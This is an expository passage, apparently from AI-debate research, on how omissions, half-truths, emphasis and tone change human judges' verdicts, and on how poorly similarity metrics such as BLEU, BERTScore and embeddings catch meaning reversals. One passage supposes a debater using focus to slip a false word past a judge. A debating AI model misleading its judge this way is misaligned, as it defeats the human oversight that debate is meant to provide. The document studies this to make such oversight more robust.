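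A judge who reads only the shorter sentence may still find it less probable than another judge finds the full one, because an exact number suggests that the debater has looked at the trial report. This may be why the probability that the judge in an earlier example gave S1 fell from 0.95 to 0.80 when the number was removed. She would be incoherent only if, after reading the short version, she gave the version with 400 patients a probability above 0.80.

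### Details that make a claim seem likelier

People often break the rule even when they see both versions side by side. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who was deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy. They attributed it to people judging probability by resemblance, since feminism fits the description of Linda. When they left out everything except that she was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake.

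Experts also made this error. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. In one case, a woman had a blood clot in her lungs, for which shortness of breath is a typical symptom and partial paralysis a very unusual one. On average across the cases, 91% of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

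In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into a businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and half the students were also given a motive, which was to stop the employee talking to the police. Only 23% of the students who weren't given the motive ranked the killing above the possibility that he was a drug addict, compared with 50% of those who were. Deleting the motive makes the claim more probable, since he might have killed for some other reason, but it made the claim seem less probable. Tversky and Kahneman point out that an attorney who guesses at a motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although each guess can only lower the probability that the whole story is true.

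A small change in the question made errors much less common. When students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% wrongly gave a higher figure for the second. Only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. The share fell to 11% when students also had to estimate first how many of the men were over 55.

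Critics, notably the psychologists Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer, argued that participants understood words such as "probability" and "and" differently from the experimenters. "Bank tellers and feminists" could mean everyone who belongs to either group. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* by repeating a study that Hertwig and Kahneman had run together. Each of 1,032 people saw one version of the question and estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted it. The average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists". The last wording is harder to misread, so ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the result.

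Asking for counts didn't remove the effect here either. Counts may help mainly when the same person answers both questions and can compare them, as in the heart-attack survey, and not when each judge sees only one version.

The same study included a character called James, from a bohemian family. People estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were Republicans and artists, so on average they did not commit the conjunction fallacy. Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that "artist" may have fitted James less well than "feminist" fitted Linda. Deleting a detail is therefore most likely to lower the probability a judge assigns when the detail fits the rest of the story well.

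### Lists that add no content

Some details don't narrow a claim. If S2 ended with "because of side effects, cost or some other reason", deleting that phrase wouldn't change when S2 is true, because "some other reason" covers every reason the list leaves out.

Such a deletion can still change a judge's probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description H has a level of support, s(H), which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of H, as opposed to an alternative A, is

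s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the theory's main assumption as a pair of inequalities. If H covers exactly the same cases as "H₁ or H₂", then

s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂).

"Joe will fly to Miami this year" should have no more support than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure." Spelling out the possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, may remind people of ones they had overlooked or draw more attention to those listed. If the list of reasons raised the support for the claim that Joe will fly from 6 to 9, and the alternative had a support of 4, the judged probability would rise from 0.60 (6/10) to 0.69 (9/13), and deleting the list would lower it to 0.60 again.

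Doctors show the effect too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half saw the same list with three more diagnoses named. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. In another experiment, each of 52 expert physicians estimated the chance of one of four outcomes for a heart-attack patient, from dying in the hospital to surviving for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

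Unpacking a description into examples can raise or lower its judged probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky found in 1997 that people thought death "from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" more likely than death "from homicide", when the alternative was accidental death. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) reports that they predicted this kind of effect in three cases but observed it in only two. In the 2001 paper's own experiment, with 162 students, naming an unlikely example lowered the average estimate from 56.2 to 44.6. One question asked how likely it was that a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals hates some types of pets. Asking whether she "hates horses or some other types of pets" makes the idea sound less plausible. Naming likely examples, such as tarantulas, left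 the average almost unchanged at 57.3.

Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people sometimes average the support for the items in a list instead of adding it up. More recent results are also mixed. *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026) calls the unpacking effect robust and reports that unpacking raised people's estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel. But Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, discuss a contrary finding that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each path to it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a replication of a related effect, in which the way a question divides the possible outcomes changes their judged probabilities. The effect appeared in several of the original scenarios, though more weakly, and was inconsistent in others.

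An experimenter who deletes a list from an argument can't predict from logic or support theory alone whether a judge's probability will rise or fall. It will probably fall if the items were plausible reasons that the judge might not have thought of, but it may rise if they were far-fetched.

### True sentences that mislead

A debater can also mislead a judge without writing a false sentence. Suppose there were six trials of the drug, each with 400 patients, and only one found lower pressure. S1 is still true. With the same figures as before, a judge who knows only about the successful trial gives the drug an 80% chance of working. But a useless drug would pass exactly one of six trials about 13% of the time, and a drug that works would almost never do so badly. A judge who knew about all six trials would therefore put the chance that the drug works far below 1%.

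The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, which explains why half-truths mislead listeners. In Tversky and Kahneman's summary, the maxim of quality requires a speaker to say only what is true, and the maxim of quantity requires her to say all of the truth that is relevant to the listener. A half-truth follows the first maxim but breaks the second. A judge who assumes that the debater is following both will infer from S1 that there were no failed trials worth mentioning.

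The maxim of quantity doesn't always call for more detail. Tversky and Kahneman extend Grice's idea to speakers who are unsure of the truth and must trade a statement's usefulness against the chance that it is false. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. Similarly, a debater could make S1 almost certain to be true by cutting it down to "A trial found something", but nobody could learn much from it.

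An experiment by Redelmeier and colleagues comes close to testing the effect of a half-truth. They described a patient with lupus, a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. Half the students then read that many diagnoses were possible, "including" five conditions, among them an infection inside the skull, bleeding around the brain and sinusitis. The others read the same statement with only sinusitis listed. Both statements were true, but 32% of the first group recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of the second.

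The experiment shows that a shorter text, though still true, can change what people decide to do, even when they have the training to fill in the gaps. The short list wasn't designed to deceive anyone, and the result doesn't prove that the students who read it reasoned badly. The longer list may have reminded some of its readers of dangerous conditions, and others may have taken it as a sign that whoever wrote it considered those conditions a real possibility.

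In a debate, the opponent can mention the other five trials. But if the debate has narrowed to S1 and the judge is asked only whether it is true, the correct answer is still yes. The error is higher in the argument, in a rule that counts one favorable trial toward the drug claim regardless of the others. Stability doesn't prevent this error, because the correct probability of S1 remains 1 throughout.

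An experimenter can test whether a deletion misleads judges by asking those who read the short version what they assume about the missing detail, such as how many other trials there were. She can then show them the detail and see whether they change their verdict. If they do, the deletion was not small for them, even if it removed only a few words.

### Dropping a whole subclaim

The largest omission removes a whole subclaim. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced stability, they compared it to a standard check in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Researchers drop each study in turn and see how far the overall result moves. Suppose five studies find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4, 5, 5, 6 and 20 points. The average is 8. Dropping the last study lowers it to 5, while dropping any other study raises it to between 8.5 and 9. The conclusion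 that the drug lowers blood pressure holds whichever study is dropped, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on one study.

Dropping a subclaim from an argument also requires deciding how to combine the remaining ones, because the original rule may no longer make sense. Suppose the experimenter drops S3 from the drug argument. If the claim still needs two true subclaims, it now needs both S1 and S2. The same is true if the original rule required every subclaim, so two different arguments become identical after the edit. In the table, the subclaims are independent and each has a probability of 0.9. The values of ρ, the limit on how much errors can grow, are for the case in which all the subclaims are true.

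| Original rule | Drug claim with S3 | Drug claim without S3 | ρ with S3 | ρ without S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three required | 0.972 | 0.81 | 1.5 | 2 |
| All required | 0.729 | 0.81 | 3 | 2 |

Dropping S3 makes the drug claim less probable under the two-out-of-three rule and more probable under the stricter one. An experimenter could also relax the rule so that either remaining subclaim is enough, which would give a probability of 0.99. A finding that removing a subclaim made judges more confident is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also states the rule that applied before and after the removal.

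Judges may not follow any of these rules. Suppose S1 and S2 each have a probability of 0.9 but S3 only 0.6. Under the two-out-of-three rule, dropping S3 lowers the probability of the drug claim from about 0.92 to 0.81, because S3, though doubtful, could make up for S1 or S2 being false. A judge who averages the strength of the subclaims would go from 0.8 to 0.9, so she would find the argument more convincing without S3.

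Dropping one subclaim at a time is also a poor test of stability for arguments that need every subclaim. If a claim requires eleven subclaims and all of them are true, removing any one leaves the claim true, as long as the rule then requires only the other ten. Yet its ρ is 11, and a single false subclaim would overturn it. To detect this, the experimenter has to keep the subclaim in the argument and make it false, for example by telling judges that the finding was wrong.

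Deleting one subclaim at a time can also miss weaknesses that subclaims share. Under the two-out-of-three rule, the drug claim survives the loss of S1 alone or S2 alone. But if the same clinic supplied the records for both, and those records are unreliable, only S3 remains and the claim fails. The experimenter should therefore also delete subclaims together when they depend on the same source.

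## Changing emphasis and tone

Changing an argument's emphasis means changing what stands out while keeping every stated fact. This can make the argument read quite differently. In practice, the words that change emphasis often change the content too, even though such an edit looks safer than an omission because it seems to leave the claims unchanged.

### Ways to shift emphasis

Linguists call the part of a sentence that carries the new or contrasting information the "focus". One way to find it is to ask what question the sentence answers. "The drug lowered her blood pressure" could answer "What did the drug do?", while "It was the drug that lowered her blood pressure" answers "What lowered her blood pressure?"

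A writer can also shift emphasis by reordering the points, changing how much space each one gets, using intensifiers such as "very", or changing the emotional tone. The table shows each method applied to the drug argument.

| Method | Edit | What a reader might wrongly add |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | S3: It is this drug that blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels. | No other drug does so. |
| Position | The argument opens with S3 instead of S1. | S3 is the main reason. |
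| Space | The debater repeats S1 at the end. | There was a second trial. |
| Intensifier | S3: The drug powerfully blocks a receptor that tightens blood vessels. | The effect is large. |
| Emotional tone | S2: Every patient whose pressure surged again had abandoned the drug. | The rise was steep, and the patients stopped by choice. |

In the last two rows, the reader is hardly at fault, because "powerfully" and "surged" are claims about size. "Crucially" is a better intensifier for an experiment because it marks S3 as important without adding a claim about receptors.

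Focus can also decide whether a sentence is true, most clearly with the word "only". Suppose the drug lowered both blood pressure and pulse in patients over 60 and did nothing for younger patients. Then "The drug lowered blood pressure only in patients over 60" is true, but "The drug lowered only blood pressure in patients over 60" is false, because their pulse fell too. Italics can make the same difference. "The drug only lowered blood pressure in *patients over 60*" suggests the true reading, while "The drug only lowered *blood pressure* in patients over 60" suggests the false one. A program that compares plain text would treat these last two sentences as identical.

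Unless a sentence contains a word like "only", changing its focus usually doesn't affect whether it is true, although "It was the drug that lowered her blood pressure" suggests that nothing else did. An experimenter who wants to change nothing but the emphasis should therefore ask raters whether each version entails the other, as with paraphrases, and show them the text with its italics.

### Emotional rewrites of real arguments

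Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, tested emotional tone on its own. They collected 250 pairs of arguments, 150 in English and 100 in German. Both arguments in a pair took the same side on the same topic, but one was meant to be emotional and the other plain. They then used GPT-4o to make the emotional argument calmer and the plain one more emotional. This gave four versions of each pair: the original, one with only the emotional argument rewritten, one with only the plain argument rewritten, and one with both rewritten.

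Five people judged each version. They said which argument they found more convincing and which made them feel stronger emotions, and could call either comparison a tie. Chen and Eger never asked them to compare an argument directly with its rewrite, because people might then have answered based on a general belief about whether emotion should count.

Chen and Eger checked whether each person's convincingness ranking of the original pair stayed the same in each of the three altered versions. The consistency rate is the share of comparisons in which it stayed the same. The positivity rate is the share in which an argument ranked higher when it was more emotional or lower when it was calmer, and the negativity rate is the share in which the opposite happened. The table shows these rates, with ≈ marking approximate figures.

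| Source of the arguments | Consistency | Positivity | Negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| British parliament, bills on animals and families | 54–62% | higher than negativity | lower than positivity |
| British parliament, war and refugees | 56% | 25% | ≈19% |
| German parliament, war and refugees | 60% | 20% | ≈20% |
| English online debate portal | just over 60% | ≈18% | ≈18% |
| German arguments written for research | ≈56% | 14% | 30% |

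In every set, the ranking stayed the same more than half the time. Across the three parliamentary sets, emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points, and most of that gap must come from the debates on bills. In the last set, emotion hurt about twice as often as it helped. Chen and Eger suggest this is because the set's topics, such as whether sharks can get cancer, call for factual evidence.

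They also ran the comparisons on 11 language models. The models' overall rates resembled people's, but the models were poor at predicting which arguments people would find more convincing. The best score in English was GPT-4o's 0.49, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about a third.

### Did tone cause the shifts?

The ranking changed in roughly 40% of the comparisons. Tone is one possible cause, but the rewrites also changed some of the content. Chen and Eger had three crowdworkers compare each of 50 rewrites with its original, and the average similarity was 4.5 out of 5. A 5 meant identical content in a different style, and a 4 meant the same claims with minor differences in content, so the average suggests that small changes in content were common. Chen and Eger instructed GPT-4o to rephrase the text while keeping the topic, stance, style and length, but didn't tell it to keep every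 fact.

In both examples that Chen and Eger print in full, the rewrite leaves out evidence. The first, meant to show emotion helping, is a British politician's description of the public response to the war in Ukraine. In the original, an association of Ukrainians in Britain had received "millions in donations", but the calmer version mentions only "financial contributions". The second, meant to show emotion hurting, is about sharks and cancer. The plain German original cites scientists' discovery of cancer in sharks, which more or less settles the question. The emotional version omits this finding and calls sharks the kings of the oceans. The missing fact could make either rewrite less convincing to a reader, whatever its tone.

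Ordinary disagreement among judges is another possible cause of the changed rankings. All five judges gave the same answer about convincingness for only about 10% of the pairs, and at least three agreed for 78%. If each had picked one of the three answers at random, at least three would still have agreed 63% of the time. Judges who disagree this much may also change their own answers on a second reading. Chen and Eger don't report having anyone judge an unchanged pair twice, so we can't tell how many rankings would have changed without an edit.

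Random changes of mind can look like an effect of emotion. Every edit makes the emotional argument calmer, its rival more emotional, or both, so a switch away from the originally emotional argument counts as a positive shift and a switch toward it counts as a negative one. Suppose 60 out of 100 first judgments favor the emotional argument and 40 favor the plain one, and a quarter of each group change at random. This gives 15 positive shifts and 10 negative ones, although tone had no effect. The excess of positive shifts in parliamentary debates may be partly because people preferred the emotional speeches to begin with.

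Tone may have had an effect even when the ranking stayed the same. If one argument is much stronger than the other, calming it could make it less convincing but still leave it in first place. Some rewrites also barely changed the emotion people felt. On Chen and Eger's scale from −1 to 1, the calmer versions in the last set lowered the emotion score only from −0.38 to −0.46.

Repeating the experiment with two controls could address most of this. Judges would see some unchanged pairs twice and some pairs in which GPT-4o had reworded an argument without changing its tone. A shift would count as an effect of tone only if it exceeded the shifts in both controls and raters had confirmed that the rewrite kept every fact.

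Tone may also affect judges even when it barely changes how convincing they find an argument. In a follow-up, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) took 200 short arguments that each contained a known fallacy, such as attacking a person instead of their claim. Language models wrote 800 versions that were more emotional, and three people judged each text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, people's score for naming the right fallacy fell from 0.56 to about 0.48. Yet they found the emotional versions only 0.04 of a standard deviation more convincing. Replacing or adding a few loaded words lowered the score about as much as adding a personal story, although it changed the length far less.

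Some of that drop may again be due to changes in content. In a preliminary check of a wider set of rewrites, people found that only 89% had kept the original faulty reasoning. One of the paper's examples of loaded wording changes people who "don't like" K-pop into people who "hate" it, a smaller group.

### Whether anyone notices

A change to a picture is, roughly, small if nobody can see it. An experimenter could likewise call an edit to a text small if judges don't notice it. This test would be convenient because it covers every kind of edit and needs no theory of meaning.

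A memory experiment published in 1967 offers some support. In it, 96 people listened to 24 recorded passages and, after each one, judged whether a test sentence was identical to a sentence in the passage or changed. Some changes affected the meaning, while others affected only the form, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. People were good at spotting both kinds when tested right after the original sentence. After another 80 syllables of the passage, only a few sentences, they could hardly detect changes of form but still caught most changes of meaning. So whether people notice an edit is a fair guide to whether its meaning has changed, but only after a short delay, since without one they also notice edits that don't change the meaning.

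Emphasis affects which changes readers notice. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues, in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004), had people read a short text twice, with a blank screen in between, and say whether a word had changed. One text was about the arrest of a man with a hat. In some versions, the preceding sentence raised the question of which man had got into trouble, which put the focus on the hat. In others, it raised only the question of what was going on that night. Readers noticed a change from "hat" to "cap" more often when the word was in focus, but they usually noticed a change from "hat" to "dog" either way. Sturt and colleagues concluded that readers store a word's meaning in more detail when it is in focus, and otherwise keep only a rough idea, such as something worn on the head.

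A later experiment with 32 students also recorded their eye movements. The students detected 78% of changes to a related word when the word was in focus and 66% when it wasn't. But they also reported a change in 16% and 21% of the unchanged texts, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. The students didn't look at the word longer on first reading when it was in focus, which suggests that focus affected what they remembered instead.

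Detection rates also depend on the task and the readers. *Change detection* reports a similar experiment in which "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or "prince". People reading only in their native language noticed nearly all the changes, with or without focus. Focus made a difference again when bilingual readers saw the first sentence in English and the second in French.

All these people were looking for changes. A judge in a debate usually sees one version and can compare it only with what she already knows, and people in that position miss much larger errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though they know that Noah built the Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the original experiments, in which people gave such answers to 52% of the distorted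 questions, even though they knew the relevant facts and the researchers had warned them that some questions might be faulty. The substitute has to be similar to the original, and nobody was fooled when Nixon replaced Noah in the question. A shared name can also make the error harder to notice, as when a question in *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* attributes Neil Armstrong's famous line on the moon to Louis Armstrong.

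Speckmann and Unkelbach checked whether people were simply being polite or careless. They gave 98 students multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted, and always offered "can't say" as an answer. The students still gave the Moses-type answer to 49% of the distorted questions. Some students may not have known the facts, since those in a separate test got only about 70% of the underlying questions right. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly.

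Changes in emphasis make the error easier to catch. *Hungarian Structural Focus* describes an experiment by Bredart and Modolo in which people more often rejected the claim when it began "It was Moses who". Song and Schwarz found in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* that people fell for the illusion less often when the question was in a hard-to-read font. But the font also led them to give fewer correct answers to the undistorted question, so they seem to have become warier in general.

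A debater could take advantage of this. Suppose it writes, "It is the receptor that explains why a trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the untreated group." The sentence focuses on the receptor, so a judge may miss the word "untreated", which makes the report of the trial false. By the noticeability test, this edit would be smaller than putting S1 into the passive voice and showing the judge both versions side by side. Noticeability therefore can't define what counts as small.

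In an experiment, a judge who recognizes a reworded argument may repeat her earlier answer just to be consistent. If the experimenter puts enough other text between the two versions, the judge will probably forget the exact wording of the first, and her second answer will be more informative.

### Is emphasis part of the argument?

One can regard emphasis as mere presentation. Adding "Crucially" to a sentence about a trial doesn't change the trial's result, so a careful judge should give each subclaim the same probability with or without the word. Both debaters will stress whatever helps them, so a judge should learn little from their emphasis or their other choices of wording.

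But a judge with limited time needs to know which points matter most, and an honest expert's emphasis is a reasonable guide. The word "Crucially" may also change how a judge thinks the argument works. Suppose she takes it to mean that the drug claim needs S3 and at least one of the other two subclaims. If each subclaim has an independent probability of 0.9, the probability of the drug claim is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89, instead of 0.97 under the two-out-of-three rule. If all three subclaims are true, ρ rises from 1.5 to 2, because an error in S3 alone can now overturn the claim. A judge who becomes less confident after reading "Crucially" could therefore be reasoning well, because she understood the word to change the argument.

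Emotional tone can be informative in the same way. Chen, Greschner and colleagues object to treating every appeal to emotion as a fallacy, since fear is justified when the house is burning. A lay judge who hears a debater say that a drug can cause angioedema may not know that this swelling can close the airway. An alarmed tone would correctly suggest to her that it is serious. A flat rewrite would remove that clue, which a doctor would not need.

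Which kinds of emphasis matter depends on the type of debate. In a recursive debate that ends with a single subclaim, the judge never sees which subclaim came first or got the most space, so only the focus, intensifiers and tone within that subclaim's text can affect her. If she reads the whole debate from start to finish, every kind of emphasis can affect her, including the order of the subclaims and the space each one gets.

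An experimenter can test which view fits by attaching "Crucially" to S1, S2 or S3 at random. One group of judges would read the argument with no explanation. The other would be told that the word's position is random and that any two subclaims are enough. For the second group, the word carries no information, so if its position still affects their verdicts, they are fragile. A larger effect in the first group would suggest that those judges were treating the debater's emphasis as evidence.

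## What similarity measures detect and miss

People can check a few dozen edits by hand, but an experiment with thousands of them needs a program that takes two texts and returns a number for how alike they are. Three versions of S1 show what this number has to capture:

- Original: A trial of 400 patients found lower pressure in the treated group.
- Paraphrase: In a 400-patient trial, the people who got the drug had lower blood pressure.
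- Reversal: A trial of 400 patients found higher pressure in the treated group.

A useful measure should put the paraphrase closer to the original than the reversal. Several common measures do the opposite.

### Counting shared words and letters

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Dividing the number of word edits by the length of the original gives the word error rate. The reversal takes one edit to a 12-word sentence, a rate of 0.08, and the paraphrase takes 12, a rate of 1. By this measure, the harmless paraphrase is a change twelve times as large as the reversal, which makes the sentence false.

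Other measures count n-grams, which are runs of n words or letters that the two texts share. BLEU, a measure that researchers developed for machine translation, uses the share of one text's word runs that also occur in the other, with a penalty if the text is too short. The reversal has 11 two-word runs, and 9 of them occur in the original. The paraphrase has 13, and none of them do. METEOR, a related measure, also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word. A third, chrF, counts runs of letters, so "patient" and "patients" mostly match. It combines precision P (the share of the edited text's runs that occur in the original) with recall R (the share of the original's runs that survive):

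chrF = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R),

where β is usually 2, which gives recall more weight.

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared these measures with human judgment. A program replaced one to three words in French sentences, and people rated 900 pairs of original and altered sentences from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (essentially the same meaning, and well written). The correlation with these ratings was 0.42 for BLEU, 0.44 for METEOR and 0.59 for chrF (1 is perfect). In a third of the pairs the replacements were deliberate typos, which favor chrF because it compares sequences of letters. In the other pairs, chrF's correlation was only slightly higher than METEOR's.

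In *Similarity between Units of Natural Language*, Mu (2022) tested the opposite case, in which the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, using 536 wordy sentences paired with concise revisions. Mu found that similarity measures captured shared wording more often than precise meaning.

### Matching words by meaning

BERTScore replaces exact matches with graded ones. A language model gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs each word in the edited text with the most similar word in the original and averages the similarities. If the edited text has m words with vectors x₁ to xₘ, and the original's words have vectors y₁, y₂ and so on, the precision is

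P = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Recall R is the same average over the original's words, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R). "Drug" in the paraphrase can now add something to the score because it is similar to "treated".

Precision and recall are more informative separately than as a combined score, which doesn't show whether words were deleted or inserted. Deleting "of 400 patients" should leave precision high, because every remaining word still has a match, but lower recall, because the deleted words have none. An insertion should lower precision and leave recall high.

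BERTScore also pairs words without checking that they play the same role. "The drug beat the placebo" and "The placebo beat the drug" contain the same words, so BERTScore can tell them apart only by how context changes the word vectors. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, tested BERTScore on PAWS, a collection in which many pairs share nearly all their words but differ in meaning. Morris reported the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. BERTScore got 0.66 on PAWS and 0.76 on ordinary pairs of questions from Quora. The Universal Sentence Encoder, an older model that turns a whole sentence into one vector, got 0.61 on PAWS and 0.83 on the Quora questions.

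### Cosine similarity and human benchmarks

An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meaning should lie close together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Researchers test embeddings on sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. A model does well if its cosine similarities rank the pairs roughly as the human ratings do, and current models do well. *TextME* (2026) reports an average rank correlation of 0.90 over six English benchmarks for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, compared with 0.86 for NV-Embed-v2 and 0.68 for CLIP, a model trained to match text with images. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026) names Octen-Embedding-8B, a fine-tuned relative of the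 Qwen model, the most robust choice for this task in English and German.

The best model can depend on the language and the test. In *A Comparative Evaluation of BERT-Based and LLM-Based Models for Indic Sentence Similarity* (2026), IndicSBERT, a specialized model, had an average correlation of 0.84 with human ratings of translated sentences in ten Indian languages, compared with 0.75 for the best model built from a large language model. On sentences originally written in Marathi, the gap was much smaller (0.90 versus 0.87).

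A model can have a high correlation and still fail to detect reversals. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 pairs, 10 of which are reversals that people rank as the least similar. A model that ranked those 10 as the most similar, and put the other 990 in perfect order, would still get a rank correlation of 0.94, higher than any of the averages above. *Advances and Challenges in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2026), a survey, also warns that correlations can hide differences between models when scores are close to the maximum.

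The human raters may not have scored reversals as very different in the first place. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of similarity in this research is mainly about topic and leaves out negation. The task is also symmetric, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out, so a pair gets one rating whichever sentence comes first. Cosine similarity is symmetric too, so it can't distinguish deleting a detail from adding one.

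### Negation and changed numbers

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a program meant to flag rewritten instructions that no longer meant the same as the original. The program flagged a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original was below 0.60. It flagged none of the 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the lowest similarity among them was 0.83. One rewrite changed an instruction to "withhold the study drug" from anyone with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and its similarity was 0.96.

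No other threshold would have worked well, because many faithful rewrites scored lower than the broken ones. The table shows, for two sets of instructions, how often a faithful rewrite had a higher cosine similarity to its original than a broken one did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| What the broken rewrite changed | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" became "should" | 0% | 13% |
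| A quantity or unit | 16% | 7% |
| Negation added or removed | 43% | 44% |
| A condition dropped | 48% | 47% |

The sets had only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, so the exact figures are uncertain. But negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, was not the worst problem here. In an argument about a trial, a changed number may be harder to detect than a negation and just as damaging.

Frias traces the failures to overlap in wording. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but restate it faithfully by replacing most of its words. Overlap here is the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. In Frias's material it was about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A measure that mostly responds to wording will therefore score the reversals as closer to the original than the restatements.

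To separate wording from meaning, Frias built a set of texts in which faithful and unfaithful versions overlapped equally with the original. Nine configurations of embedding models distinguished the two with AUCs from 0.44 to 0.82. When the unfaithful versions were reversals and all versions had high overlap, the two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90. So some embeddings reflect a reversal, but differences in wording usually mask it. The evidence is limited to ten pairs of each kind per task, all labeled by one person.

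*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) supports this explanation with measurements on the text half of an image-and-text model. Adding "not" to a phrase moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction. If both embeddings have length 1, a shift of 0.31 gives a cosine of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. A program that looked for movement in that direction might detect the negation, even though the cosine barely changes.

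### Why long arguments hide small reversals

A reversed sentence should be even harder to detect in a long text. As a simplified model, suppose an argument's embedding is the mean of 20 sentence vectors of length 1, and that this mean has length 0.7. Reversing one sentence's vector, from v to −v, moves the mean by 2/20 = 0.1. The most that a shift of 0.1 can turn a vector of length 0.7 is the angle whose sine is 0.1/0.7. The cosine between the old and new embeddings is therefore at least

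√(1 − (0.1/0.7)²) ≈ 0.99.

The table gives the lowest possible cosine for other lengths, if the mean always has length 0.7.

| Sentences in the argument | Lowest cosine after reversing one vector |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.9996 |

Even this overstates the effect, because negating a sentence doesn't reverse its vector. In the "withhold" example the cosine was 0.96, so if both vectors have length 1, the sentence's vector moved by only about 0.28. In an argument of 20 sentences, that would move the mean by 0.014, and the cosine between the old and new means would be at least 0.9998.

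These figures are inferred from the model. Real embedding models usually process the whole text together, and some words may count for more than others. Still, observations of longer texts are consistent with dilution. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence saying that more funding for university grants "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of the two versions gave a cosine of 0.98, so the contradictory pair scored as more similar than the pair that agreed. Morris notes that replacing one word affects the score less as the text gets longer, and that some researchers therefore compare only the 15 words around each replacement.

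One 44-word sentence is weak evidence about arguments of 20 sentences. An experimenter can measure the effect on her own material by reversing one sentence in each argument and computing the cosine for the whole text. If the cosine stays near 1, she should compare the arguments sentence by sentence and report the lowest score instead of the average. In a recursive debate that ends with S1, she should compare only the versions of S1, because the judge never reads the surrounding text and including it would keep the score high despite the edit.

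### Entailment in both directions

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates the probability that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Running it again with the texts swapped tests entailment in the other direction. If entailment is likely in both directions, the texts probably have the same content.

Khobragade, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Translation Evaluation Using Bi-directional Entailment*, combined the two results into one score. They converted each entailment probability P into odds and multiplied:

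score = P₁/(1 − P₁) × P₂/(1 − P₂).

When the measure was used to compare translations with a human reference translation, its average correlation with human scores was 0.96 for the systems in a 2014 translation contest, compared with 0.87 for BLEU. That is a good result for ranking whole systems, whose scores average over many sentences, but it doesn't show that the measure is reliable for a single edit.

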